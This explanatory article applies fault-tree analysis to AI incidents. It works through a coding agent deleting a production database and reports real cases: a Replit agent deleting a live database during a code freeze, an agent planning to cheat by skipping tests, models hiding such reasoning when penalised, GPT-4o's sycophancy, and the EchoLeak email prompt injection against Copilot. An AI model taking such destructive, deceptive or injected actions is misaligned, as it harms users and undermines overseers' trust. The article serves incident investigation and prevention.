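# Fault-tree analysis of AI incidents and the choice of control changes

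## What a fault tree is and what it adds after an AI incident

Fault tree analysis is a safety engineering method for working out how an accident happened or could happen. The analyst picks one harmful outcome, asks which conditions would have to hold for it to occur, repeats the question for each condition, and stops at those that need no further explanation. The result is a diagram with the harm at the top and its causes branching out below, linked by the logical words AND and OR. Engineers mostly draw fault trees before anything has gone wrong, to find weak points in a design. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a manual for NASA's safety office, also recommends them after a failure, to diagnose it and to compare possible fixes by their effect on the chance of a repeat.

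The main thing a fault tree can add after an AI incident is a way to compare proposed repairs. There are usually several, such as blocking the dangerous command, removing the access, or requiring a person to approve the action. A narrative of what happened does not rank them. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe the argument that tends to follow, in which the advocates of each corrective measure claim that theirs brings the most benefit, and they may be right from the perspective of their own part of the system. A fault tree puts all the proposals on one diagram of the same harm.

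The term "AI incident" has a semi-official definition. It comes from the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), the product of more than 18 months of talks among experts and policymakers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives the proposed wording. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

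- injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violation of human rights, or breach of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

If the development or use of an AI system is only potentially harmful, the OECD calls the event an AI hazard. An incident does not require a malfunction, so a system that works exactly as its makers built it can still be at the centre of one. The word "indirectly" in the definition also covers harms that needed several other things to go wrong. Both points apply strongly to agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task by taking actions through tools, such as running code or calling other services. An agent rarely does damage alone, since usually someone gave it access and a safeguard let the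 action through.

Fault-tree analysis began in the early 1960s, when Bell Telephone Laboratories studied the launch control system of the US Air Force's Minuteman nuclear missile. Ericson (1999), a set of slides on the method's history, credits H. Watson of Bell Labs and A. Mearns and dates the work to about 1961, as does Jahanian (2025), *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*. The more common date of 1962 matches a Bell report of September 15, 1962, which Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, from about 1963, credits with the concept. Boeing used the method to estimate the probability that a Minuteman would launch inadvertently or wrongly and to find the failures that contributed too much to it. The plan also asked for recommended corrective measures, so fault trees have been linked to the choice of fixes almost from the start. Boeing began using the method in civil aircraft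 design around 1966. The nuclear industry turned to this kind of risk analysis after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. NASA, which had given up on calculating such risks early in the Apollo programme, returned to it after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986.

### Events, gates and cut sets

Each fault tree explains exactly one harmful outcome, called the top event. A basic event is a condition at the bottom of the tree, which the analyst does not break down further. Intermediate events lie between the top event and the basic events, and the analyst explains each one using other events in the tree. In a standard tree, every event either occurs or does not.

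A gate is the logical link between an event and its causes. With an AND gate, the event occurs only if all the causes do, and with an OR gate, any one is enough. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, an introduction for aircraft designers and managers, gives a simple rule for choosing between them. If a condition would cause the event above it by itself, the analyst uses OR. Otherwise, the analyst works out which conditions are necessary and sufficient for that event and joins them with AND. The guide's example is a component with a safety monitor that catches its failures, so disaster requires the component to fail AND the monitor to have failed too. Safeguards normally enter a tree through an AND gate like this one.

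The following example and its numbers are invented. A company uses a coding agent for maintenance tasks on its software. During one task, the agent deletes the production database, which customers depend on. It could do this only because it had a production credential, a key or password for the live system. There were two ways for it to get one: the company could have granted it, or somebody could have left one in the agent's workspace files. An automatic filter should have caught the command, and a person should have stopped it.

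```
T   production database deleted
└── AND
    ├── A   agent issues a destructive command        0.01
    ├── OR  agent has a production credential
    │   ├── C   it was granted one                    0.2
    │   └── L   one was left in its workspace         0.05
    ├── F   automatic filter misses the command       0.1
    └── H   no person stops it                        0.5
```

Written on one line, the fault tree is T = A AND (C OR L) AND F AND H. The numbers are probabilities per task. An F of 0.1 means the filter misses one destructive command in ten, and an H of 0.5 means a person stops half of them.

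Every event in this tree could happen without any component malfunctioning. The database carried out a valid command that arrived with a valid credential. Stamatelatos and colleagues distinguish failures, in which a component does not do its job, from the wider class of faults, which also includes a component doing its job at the wrong moment. In their example, a bridge lifts because its attendant gave an untimely command. The lifting is a fault even though the bridge has not failed. An analyst who looks only for malfunctions in an agent's software will miss events like C, which may have been a deliberate decision that looked reasonable at the time.

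A cut set is any set of basic events that together suffice for the top event, and it is minimal if no smaller set inside it also suffices. *BFL* (2022), a paper that builds a logic for reasoning about fault trees, defines this formally. Each basic event takes the value 1 or 0, and a function of these values returns 1 when the top event occurs. A cut set is an assignment for which the function returns 1, and a minimal cut set is one that contains no other cut set. The set {A, C, L, F, H} is a cut set for the database deletion, but it is not minimal, because it would still be a cut set if either C or L were removed.

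To find the minimal sets, start from the top event and keep replacing each gate with its inputs. Jahanian walks through the standard procedure for doing this in a table: the inputs of an AND gate stay together in one row, each input of an OR gate opens a new row, and a final pass removes the redundant rows. The example tree has one OR gate with two inputs, so it ends with two rows:

- {A, C, F, H}
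- {A, L, F, H}

Each minimal cut set has four members. If a set had only one, that event could cause the harm on its own, and Stamatelatos and colleagues identify such events as frequent weak links and natural targets for prevention. The database had no such event, so someone who checked any one of its safeguards before the incident could have correctly said that losing it would not by itself delete anything.

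Minimal path sets are the counterpart of minimal cut sets and help in deciding what to repair. A minimal path set is a smallest set of basic events whose absence guarantees that the top event does not occur. This tree has four: {A}, {F}, {H} and {C, L}. The last has two members because of the OR gate. If the company withdraws the credential it granted but never searches the workspace for another, the second route stays open, whichever credential the agent used this time.

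The arithmetic follows the gates. Assume for now that the basic events are independent, so that the occurrence of one tells us nothing about the others. An AND gate then multiplies probabilities. An OR gate adds them and subtracts the overlap:

P(C OR L) = 0.2 + 0.05 − (0.2 × 0.05) = 0.24

P(T) = 0.01 × 0.24 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00012

That is about one task in 8,300, so an agent that does a thousand tasks a day would delete the database roughly every eight days.

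Software for large trees often approximates the total probability by adding up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. For this tree the sum is 0.0001 + 0.000025 = 0.000125, which is slightly too high because it double-counts the tasks in which both credentials are present. Jahanian gives the general result that the sum is an upper limit on the true figure, which makes it a cautious estimate as well as an easy one to compute. He also shows how to tighten it by factoring out the events that every cut set shares. Here those events are A, F and H, which have a joint probability of 0.0005. Multiplying this by 0.24, the probability that at least one credential is present, gives the exact figure of 0.00012.

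Independence is the assumption to worry about. In general, the probability that two events both occur is the probability of one times the probability of the other *given that the first has occurred*. Suppose the commands the filter misses are those that look like routine clean-up. A human reviewer would probably approve them too. If the chance that nobody stops the command rises from 0.5 to 0.9 once the filter has missed it, P(T) becomes 0.000216, nearly double, even though the filter is no worse. Engineers call it a common cause when one condition makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together.

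The usual control changes, meaning changes to a system or its supervision that aim to prevent a recurrence, each fit somewhere in this tree. A guardrail is an automatic check that blocks, alters or flags an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions. The filter is a guardrail, and tightening it makes F less likely. Scope is the set of tools, data, credentials, networks and tasks that the system can reach, and narrowing it addresses C and L. An oversight checkpoint stops work until a person reviews and approves it, which addresses H. None of these changes addresses A, the agent's tendency to issue the command. Changing that tendency is up to whoever trains or instructs the model.

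In *Requirements and Risks II*, a lecture for a Carnegie Mellon course on machine learning in production, Kang explains that any such change either eliminates a cut set or makes one larger. If the company permanently removes credentials from the workspace, {A, L, F, H} disappears. If it adds a second filter, both sets gain a fifth member, so one more thing has to go wrong before the harm occurs. Analysts can judge how much each change is worth using importance measures, which quantify how much the top event's probability depends on one basic event.

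### Event trees, failure mode analysis and five whys

Fault trees have several relatives, and the differences matter because each relative would have turned up something different about the deleted database.

An event tree runs forward from a trigger, such as a fire, and branches at each step on whether the next safeguard works, until every branch reaches an outcome. For the coding agent, the trigger could be the credential in the workspace. On one branch the agent never opens the file. On another it uses the credential to delete the database, and on a third it copies customer records somewhere they should not be. A fault tree for the deletion will not show the third branch, which ends in a different harm. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend a fault tree when the analyst knows the harm and a forward method when the analyst knows the triggers, with both needed for a complete set of accident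 sequences. After an incident the harm is known, so the fault tree is the natural place to begin.

Failure mode and effects analysis starts from the parts, listing every component, each way it can fail, and the effect on the whole system. The handbook's example is a pair of amplifiers in parallel, each with a one in a thousand chance of failing. Nine in ten failures are "open" failures, which do no harm as long as the other amplifier works, and the analysis treats the remaining tenth as critical. Counting only critical failures gives a system failure probability of 0.0002, against 0.002 if every component failure counted. This is more accurate, but the table considers one failure at a time, so it leaves out the case in which both amplifiers fail open. That omission is small for the amplifiers, but not for the database. A filter that misses a command does no harm if a person is watching, and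 an unwatched agent does no harm if the filter works, so the table would mark every failure "non-critical" and leave out the combination that made them dangerous.

Many companies use a routine called "five whys" after an outage. The investigator asks why the problem occurred, then why that cause occurred, and continues for about five rounds. Why did the database disappear? The agent sent a delete command. Why did the command work? The agent had a production credential. Why did it have one? An engineer had granted it during an urgent repair. Why was it still there? Nobody was responsible for withdrawing it. This chain leads to a sensible recommendation about expiring credentials. Another investigator could have asked at the second step why nobody stopped the command, and would have ended with a recommendation about reviewers. Both chains are accurate, but the routine has no way to show that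 the harm needed both causes. An investigator could also easily finish the first chain without learning about L, because the credential in the workspace played no part this time. Branching the questions at every step can avoid these problems, and it produces a fault tree without the gates.

### Use on AI systems so far

Recommendations to use fault trees for AI systems are easier to find than examples. CSIRO's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)* is an entry in a catalogue of responsible-AI practices from Australia's national science agency. It recommends that project managers use the method, during design or once the system is running, to see how small ethical failures lead to system-level ones. The known uses it lists are the missile launch control study, Boeing's civil aircraft and a US Army engineering handbook, none of which is an AI system.

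Kang's university slides present fault trees as a tool for machine-learning systems and include accident investigation among their uses. The premise is that a model will eventually make mistakes, and engineers must keep them from becoming catastrophes. The worked example is a car's lane-keeping assistant. Kang explains how to calculate the top event's probability but doesn't require students to do it, and asks them why it is especially hard for software. Part of the difficulty is that engineers can measure a valve's failure rate by testing many identical valves, while a language model's error rate changes with the task, the wording and the model version. In practice, a figure like the 0.01 for event A is hard to obtain.

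Published reports on AI incidents seem to rely mostly on narrative, with a timeline, an explanation and a list of changes. No AI developer appears to have published a formal fault tree of one of its own incidents, and regulation had not pushed developers to do so, at least by mid-2025. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the third draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for the "chain of events" behind an incident and a root cause analysis, but that the EU had not yet described how to conduct such an analysis or what information to use.

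Researchers have started to fill that gap, mostly by sorting causes into kinds. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes three: system factors, such as training and design choices; contextual factors, such as the inputs an agent received; and cognitive errors in what the agent observed, understood, decided or did. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) groups 385 faults from real agentic systems into 34 types and uses data mining to find which types tend to occur with which symptoms and root causes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), written for insurers, recommends that investigators reconstruct the incident from logs and trace its causes back to the organisation's own decisions, as aviation investigators do. The categories suggest where to look for a fault tree's basic events, and the mined associations may suggest branches that nobody had thought of. But classifying an event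 does not establish whether the harm would have happened without it, and the choice of a fix depends on knowing that.

CSIRO lists three drawbacks of its own. Each tree examines only one top event, so if the coding agent had also leaked customer records, the company would need a second tree. A few trees can be enough, though. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, the Minuteman analysts drew only three, one per undesired event, and careful analysis of those gave a complete overview of a complex system. Scaling is a more serious problem, because large systems produce trees with a great many events and gates. The NASA handbook mentions risk models, such as the one for the Space Shuttle, with hundreds of fault trees and tens of thousands of accident sequences. Even a large tree can miss faults. Kang tells students that a complete tree is in general impossible because there are probably faults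 that nobody thought of, and the NASA handbook says that a tree covers only the faults its analyst judged realistic.

The remaining drawback, probably the most serious for agents, is that a fault tree can hardly capture time. An AND gate records that several things were all true, but not their order or how long each lasted. Engineers have built extensions for this. Boeing's guide includes a "priority AND" gate, whose inputs must occur in a set sequence, and the NASA handbook devotes a chapter to dynamic fault trees. Suppose the company granted the credential for the third step of a long task, where the agent did need it, and the agent used it to delete the database at the fortieth. A plain fault tree would show the same event C as if the agent had held the credential from the start. It would not show withdrawing the credential after step three as a possible fix unless the analyst rewrote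 C as "the agent still has a production credential when it issues the command", and the analyst would need a timeline next to the tree to notice that the rewrite is needed.

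## Stating the top event and building the tree from evidence

Rewriting event C revealed a new repair. The wording of the top event matters even more, because it determines which branches the tree has. What happened in the running example could be described as "the agent ran a delete command", "production data deleted" or "customer data lost for good".

An agent can run a delete command even if its credentials do not cover the database, but the command will have no effect. A tree for "the agent ran a delete command" therefore needs only A (the agent issues the command), F (the filter misses it) and H (nobody stops it). The probability that all three occur is 0.0005 per task. Because this tree has no credential branch, it gives no reason to consider narrowing the agent's access. The event also isn't a harm in itself, since coding agents routinely delete temporary files.

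With "production data deleted" as the top event, the tree again includes the credential branch, and the figure returns to 0.00012. Taken literally, this top event also covers deletions unrelated to AI, such as those caused by an engineer's typing mistake. The example tree leaves those out, so its top event is more precisely "production data deleted during an agent's task".

"Customer data lost for good" puts one more condition on top:

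```
D   customer data lost for good            0.000012
└── AND
    ├── T   production database deleted    0.00012
    └── B   no usable backup               0.1
```

The 0.1 for B is invented, like the other numbers. At a thousand tasks a day, the company would have a deletion about every eight days and lose data permanently about every 83. Backups appear as a possible repair only when the top event is worded this way. Unlike a guardrail, a narrower scope or a checkpoint, they leave the deletion as likely as before and limit the damage. This wording also makes it relevant where the backups are stored. If the agent's credential covers the backup storage too, and the same command clears it, B is certain whenever T occurs. The probability of D then returns to 0.00012, as though the company had no backups.

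For an incident, the top event should be the harm that people actually suffered, with its place and time. This isn't always the most severe wording. If the company restored everything after six hours, D never happened, and the right top event is "Customers without service for six hours". The slow restoration becomes one of its branches. Milder descriptions, such as the deletion itself, stay in the tree as intermediate events.

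*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public disclosures about AI agents and similarly separates realised harm, which a real party suffered, from demonstrated harm, which somebody only showed to be possible. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a software development platform, reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. That counts as realised harm. EchoLeak, in which researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data, counts as demonstrated harm because nobody documented harm to a customer. A fault tree for EchoLeak can still be worth drawing, but it is a forecast of what could happen.

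The Replit case also shows why the top event should not contain a cause. If the top event is "the agent disobeyed the code freeze", every branch is about obedience. With "live database deleted during a code freeze", analysts can also ask why the agent could still write to the database during the freeze.

### Where a branch should stop

HPOG's *Introduction to AcciMap*, a guide to another accident-mapping method, points out that any causal chain could in theory be traced back to the big bang. A workable rule is to stop at an event that evidence can confirm and somebody can change, because otherwise the chain ends in a guess or in something the company can't repair.

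On the branch for the granted credential, "the agent still had a production credential" passes because an access log can confirm it and an administrator can withdraw the credential. One step down, "nobody has the job of withdrawing emergency credentials" also passes because a list of duties would confirm it and a manager could assign the job. Below that might be "the company grew faster than its operations team". Staff records could confirm this, but nobody will reverse the growth, so the branch should stop one step earlier.

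When several events on a branch pass, the lowest is usually the best one to fix, because the repair also covers credentials that played no part in this incident. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a handbook chapter on incident analysis, makes a related distinction between root causes, which threaten future safety, and the causal factors of one particular incident. The higher events should still stay in the tree, because an administrator can withdraw the credential the same day, whereas a new rule about expiry may take months.

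Some events are easy to confirm but no one can control them, such as a stranger sending a hostile email. They belong in the tree if the harm could not have happened without them, but the analyst does not develop them further and looks for a repair among the events that an AND gate joins to them. Different parties can change different events, so it helps to write next to each basic event who could change it. For example, a company that rents a model cannot retrain it, and the model's developer cannot withdraw the company's credentials.

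People are most tempted to stop at the basic event "The model misbehaved", which fails both parts of the rule. No record could refute it, because any output that came before the harm would count as misbehaviour, and no one can change it without knowing which behaviour it refers to and what led to it. It may also identify the wrong component. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* includes 24 faults whose visible symptom was odd behaviour by an agent, such as repeated steps, broken role instructions or lost context. In 12 of them, the root cause was state management, the ordinary code that tracks what an agent has done so far, so retraining the model would probably not have fixed them.

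People also make the opposite mistake. Oso's *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a software vendor's register of incidents, describes an AI-assisted disruption at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that interrupted a cost-analysis system for 13 hours. AWS attributed it to a failure of user access control rather than to AI autonomy. But if the agent's action and the permission that allowed it were both necessary, they are inputs to the same AND gate, and attributing the disruption to one does not rule out the other as a cause. AWS's repairs, which included mandatory peer review and tighter permissions, correspond to H and C in the example. They may well have been the right repairs, but the tree still needs a branch for the agent's action.

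### Candidate causes and the records that test them

An analyst needs candidate explanations to replace "the model misbehaved." The three kinds of factor in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* are a good source, because the framework links each kind to the records that could test it.

| Kind of factor | Where to look | Records that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| System | training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding | system documentation, change logs, logs of the scaffolding's components |
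| Contextual | task definition, tools, information | user prompts, outside content the agent read, each tool's version, permissions, state and errors |
| Cognitive | observation, understanding, decision-making, action execution | written reasoning, responses and actions |

The system prompt is the developer's standing instruction to the model. Scaffolding is the code around a model that assembles its inputs and passes its outputs to tools. One example of a system factor is the May 2025 change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, which led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A limit on requests can be a contextual factor. If it keeps a support agent from reaching a customer's order history, the agent may fall back on generic advice. A coding agent makes a cognitive error when it overlooks existing code and plans a duplicate. In this framework,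 "cognitive" refers only to visible flaws in what an agent does and does not imply a human-like mind.

Tool documentation provides evidence only about contextual factors, and change logs only about system factors. The activity log, which contains the model's written reasoning, its actions and their timestamps, can provide evidence about all three kinds of factor. An investigator who can secure only one kind of record should therefore choose the activity log.

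It would be a mistake to place the three kinds side by side under an OR gate. In the framework, cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but they arise because of system and contextual factors, so those usually belong underneath. Suppose the coding agent's task was to remove an old test database. Event A could then look like this:

```
A   agent issues a destructive command
└── AND
    ├── A1  task is to delete a test database                confirmed
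    └── A2  agent treats production as the test database     supported
        └── OR
            ├── A3  tool output did not name the database    open
            ├── A4  scaffolding cut the name off             ruled out
            └── A5  name was there, but model overlooked it  open
```

The user's prompt confirms A1. The scaffolding's log rules out A4 because it shows that every line from the tool reached the model. It does not show what the lines contained, so A3 and A5 stay open until somebody finds their text. A5 is the part of "the model misbehaved" that the other events do not cover. It now passes the stopping rule, because the exact input to the model would confirm or refute it and a developer could respond by changing the training, the instructions or the model.

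An analyst can check the tree for forgotten branches against the faults in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*. The researchers drew a representative sample of 385 faults from 13,602 closed bug reports and accepted code changes in 40 popular open-source agent projects. They assigned 155 faults to infrastructure and reliability, 86 to reasoning and control, 67 to context and memory, and 62 to tools and outside services, which adds up to 370 rather than 385. The most common root cause, with 101 of the 361 they coded, was a data mismatch, in which one component produced data in a form the next did not expect. Changes in outside software libraries came second, with 79. Of the 145 developers they surveyed, 83.8% said the list covered the faults they had encountered.

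These proportions should not go into a fault tree as probabilities, though. The sample consists of software bugs, many of which caused a crash or a failed installation, whereas the deletion in the example could happen only if everything ran smoothly. Logs also need careful reading, because a log entry can be wrong for the same reasons as any other output of the system. In 29 of the study's cases, the root cause was that errors lost their context as they passed between components, and one project recorded incorrect figures about its own database operations.

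### Branches without evidence

The labels in the tree for A are one way to track what is known. An event marked "confirmed" or "ruled out" needs a record, which the analyst should name next to the event. "Supported" means that some evidence fits the event but does not settle whether it happened. "Open" means that no available record settles whether it happened. Fault-tree notation has long used a diamond for events that an analyst leaves undeveloped, often because the information is missing.

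An open branch has to stay in the tree, because if it disappears, readers will assume that somebody checked it. Kumar and colleagues follow the same principle in their registry. When a record doesn't mention a guardrail, they count it as "unknown" rather than as evidence that there was none. The cautious way to calculate with an unknown is to try both extremes. Suppose nobody can tell how often a stray credential sits in the agent's workspace, and call that frequency L. With L at 0, the probability of the deletion is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0001. With L at 1, some credential is always present and the probability is 0.0005. That fivefold range is a good reason to search the workspaces first. Kumar and colleagues did something similar with 113 records in which it was debatable whether the agent had acted. The share of agent-acted records with real harm was 33% under their own labels, and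 between 27% and 42% depending on how the doubtful records were resolved.

An agent's written reasoning can help to close a branch, but it should rarely be the only evidence for doing so. Many models write out intermediate steps before they act. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites an evaluation in which this text revealed an OpenAI agent's plan to cheat by skipping software tests. It also cites research showing that written reasoning does not always reflect the process that produces a model's answer. Penalising models in training for writing about cheating can also lead them to hide it. So if the coding agent wrote "this is the test copy, safe to delete", that supports A2 without proving it. The investigator should check whether anything in the input could have suggested a test copy, and whether the agent behaves differently when the database's name is clearly visible. The absence of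 an incriminating sentence proves even less. An explanation that the agent gives afterwards, when asked, is weaker evidence again, because the model generates it from a new prompt.

Public evidence can fill in only part of a fault tree for EchoLeak. An email carried hidden instructions, and Copilot's underlying model followed them. From public information, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* could establish that the scaffolding neither caught the malicious input nor blocked the harmful output, and that Copilot had access to the inbox. It could not establish whether the model failed to tell the hidden commands from a trusted request, or recognised them and complied anyway. The paper does not draw a fault tree, but in one these two possibilities would be open events under an OR gate. They may need different repairs, because clearer marking of untrusted text helps with the first but may do little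 for the second. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability, but judging whether the fix was adequate would require activity logs, reasoning traces and a record of the changes, none of which is public.

Such records can also disappear. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission considers it essential for providers to record relevant information before a serious incident occurs, because the traces are often scattered and easily overwritten. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reports that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Under agreements with some approved customers, it kept nothing. The first step in building a tree may therefore be to stop the deletion of logs.

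### What companies publish and what the EU requires

Outsiders usually have very little evidence from which to build a tree. Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that 24% of the incidents (about 14) came with full disclosure of the root cause and 12% (about 7) with the exact model and version. The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, so logs kept for only 30 days could already be deleted when an outsider asked for them. These are a vendor's counts, and the vendor judged what qualifies as "full" disclosure, but the gap in disclosure is large enough that a stricter or looser definition would hardly close it.

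The Agent Incident Registry has similar gaps. Kumar and colleagues drew its 487 records from 602 candidates, found through 17 kinds of source, after merging duplicates. The sources for 390 of the records do not describe how the safeguards performed, and the agent's level of tool access is unknown in all 487. For the database example, that would mean no information on F and H in most cases and none on C in any. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of them with real harm, so the tree for an agent incident does not always need an attacker's branch. Analysts cannot calculate failure rates from the registry because it covers only published incidents, and safeguards that worked are seldom reported. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

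Regulators can ask companies for more than they publish. The EU's final code of practice for general-purpose AI (artificialintelligenceact.eu) commits developers who sign it to reporting serious incidents involving their most capable models. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. The firm adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. Permanent loss of customer data might count as a serious incident where a six-hour outage would not, so choosing between those two top events may also have legal consequences.

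Under the code, a report must include the chain of events and "a root cause analysis with a description of the model's outputs" that led to the incident. The analysis must also cover the factors behind those outputs, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Developers who lack some of this information must record that, much as an analyst marks a branch open. The measure doesn't specify a method, so either a fault tree or a narrative would be acceptable. Because the analysis centres on the model's outputs, a developer could comply by explaining event A at length while mentioning a customer's forgotten credential only in the chain of events.

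The reporting deadlines also allow a developer to choose a repair before explaining the cause, so the analysis may not guide the repair. The initial report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. It must state what the developer has done or intends to do, but need not include the root cause analysis. Developers then send updates every four weeks with any further information they have. The complete report is due up to 60 days after the incident is "resolved", which under the code means that the developer has already adopted corrective measures.

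The reports go to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, so they may not fill the gap in public information. Companies also don't have to sign the code. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says they may show compliance with the underlying law in other ways, and that the Commission will start enforcement on 2 August 2026.

### The objection from systems theory

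Some safety researchers think that a fault tree is the wrong tool for investigating accidents in complex systems. The best-known is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, who developed an alternative called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An accident can arise from the way parts interact, even when each part does what its designers intended.
2. A fault tree explains an accident by listing failures.
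3. A fault tree can therefore miss the real problem, which is often a missing constraint on how the parts interact.
4. Investigators know how the story ended, so the "root" they pick tends to be whatever looks wrong in hindsight, and another investigator could have stopped elsewhere.
5. Repairs aimed at that root leave the dangerous conditions in place.

John Allspaw, a software engineer, makes a related case in an essay on "the infinite hows". He argues that asking why something happened tends to produce a single chain of causes and often a culprit, while asking how it happened brings out the conditions people were working in and has no natural stopping point. The CAA's *Findings and observations*, the UK aviation regulator's guidance on breaches of its rules, also warns against "a simple, linear model, such as a fault tree", because investigators may ignore important factors and settle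 for quick fixes that treat the symptoms. "Linear" seems a better description of five whys than of a branching tree, but a tree can leave things out too.

An AI incident can occur without an obviously broken part. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, which became excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* quotes the company's explanation that several changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have made the model sycophantic when combined. An investigator who checked each change separately for a defect might have found nothing.

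The argument's weak point is its claim that a fault tree lists only failures, since the tree for the deleted database needed no broken part. An analyst can write an interaction as an event, such as "the filter and the reviewer both let through commands that look like routine clean-up". A missing constraint can also be an event, such as "nothing stops an agent on a clean-up task from holding a production credential". For GPT-4o, an AND gate could join the changes to the absence of any check that caught their combined effect. People could confirm and change each of these events, so they pass the stopping rule.

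This reply works for interactions that the analyst has already thought of, but a fault tree has no procedure for finding others. CAST is better at finding them. The analyst first maps who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they get, then asks which constraint each controller should have enforced and why its decisions seemed reasonable at the time. For the coding agent, that map would include the manager who set the reviewer's workload, who is not in the tree. An analyst can use such a map to find candidate events and a fault tree to combine them, which is probably the best use of both.

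Gradual change is harder to represent in a fault tree. The reviewer in the example misses half of all destructive commands. A year earlier, the reviewer may have missed only one in ten, before hundreds of harmless requests a week made approval a habit. Each month without an incident may also have led the company to send the reviewer more requests. A tree can include the event "reviewer approves out of habit", but it can't represent the feedback loop that made this event steadily more likely.

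The reply hardly addresses the objection about hindsight. Once missing constraints count as events, an analyst can list them endlessly: no second reviewer, no delay before deletion, no alarm, no rule against clean-up tasks on Fridays. Testing which events mattered in this incident will remove some of these, but the analyst still chose what to test. The stopping rule may even make things worse, since it is easier to say "somebody can change it" of something cheap and close at hand, such as a filter, than of a staffing decision made two years earlier. The CAA's guidance suggests peer review of the results. A stricter version would have a second analyst build a tree from the same records without seeing the first, which would at least show where the two analysts stopped at different points.

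## Telling the actual cause from the possible ones

A fault tree has the same minimal cut sets before and after an accident. For the deleted database, they are {A, C, F, H} and {A, L, F, H}, where C is the granted credential and L is the one left in the workspace. These sets cover every deletion that the tree allows. To explain one deletion, an investigator also needs to know which of these events occurred that day and which contributed to it. An actual cause is an event that contributed to this incident, not just one that could cause such incidents.

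Under the usual test, the but-for test from law, an event is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose the records confirm all five events, so the agent had both credentials. Without the command, the database would still exist, so A passes. F and H also pass, since either a working filter or an alert reviewer would have prevented the deletion. C fails because without the granted credential, the agent could still have used the one in its workspace, and L fails because the agent could have used the granted one. Neither credential was a cause under this test, even though the agent needed one of them to delete anything.

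Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it gives people an easy excuse. The team that granted the credential can truthfully say that the deletion could have happened without it, and so can whoever left the other credential in the workspace.

With the example's probabilities, both credentials are present in 1% of tasks (0.2 × 0.05) and at least one is present in 24%. About one deletion in 24 would therefore be overdetermined, and the but-for test would work for the rest. This assumes the two credentials are independent, but a company that forgets to withdraw one credential probably forgets others, so the true share may well be higher.

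### Actual causes in a fault tree

*Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) applies a theory that the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed for cases like this. The theory has three versions, called the original, updated and modified definitions. Under the modified definition, which is the simplest, a cause in a fault tree is a minimal set of events that occurred and without which the top event would not have occurred.

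In symbols, let E be the set of basic events that occurred, and let φ(S) be 1 if the events in a set S are enough for the top event and 0 if they aren't. A set X of events from E is an actual cause if:

- φ(E) = 1, so the top event occurred;
- φ(E \ X) = 0, so it would not have occurred without the events in X;
- no smaller set inside X meets the second condition.

For the database, E is {A, C, L, F, H}. Removing C leaves {A, L, F, H}, which is still a cut set, so {C} is not a cause. Removing both credentials, C and L, leaves {A, F, H}, which is not a cut set, so {C, L} is a cause. {A}, {F} and {H} are also causes. {A, C} is not a cause, because removing A alone would have been enough.

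These four causes are also the minimal path sets of the whole tree, but only because every event occurred. Caltais and colleagues prove that, in general, the causes are the minimal path sets of the part of the tree whose events occurred. If the workspace had been clean that day, {C} alone would have been a cause, and withdrawing the granted credential would have prevented that deletion.

Under the original definition, C and L are separate causes, because the investigator may also imagine changes to other events. If L had been absent, the deletion would have depended on C, which is enough to make C a cause. The updated definition adds a condition to exclude far-fetched hypotheticals. C counts as a cause only if the deletion still occurs when L is switched off and everything else stays as it was. The deletion does still occur, so C meets the condition, and L meets it in the same way.

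| Events that occurred | But-for test | Modified definition | Original and updated definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, F, H | A, C, F, H | {A}, {C}, {F}, {H} | A, C, F, H |
| A, C, L, F, H | A, F, H | {A}, {F}, {H}, {C, L} | A, C, L, F, H |

The modified definition seems more useful for choosing a repair, since {C, L} shows that the company has to deal with both credentials. Someone reading a plain list of five causes might fix only C and expect that to be enough. The list is better for establishing who contributed, because neither team can use the other's mistake as an excuse.

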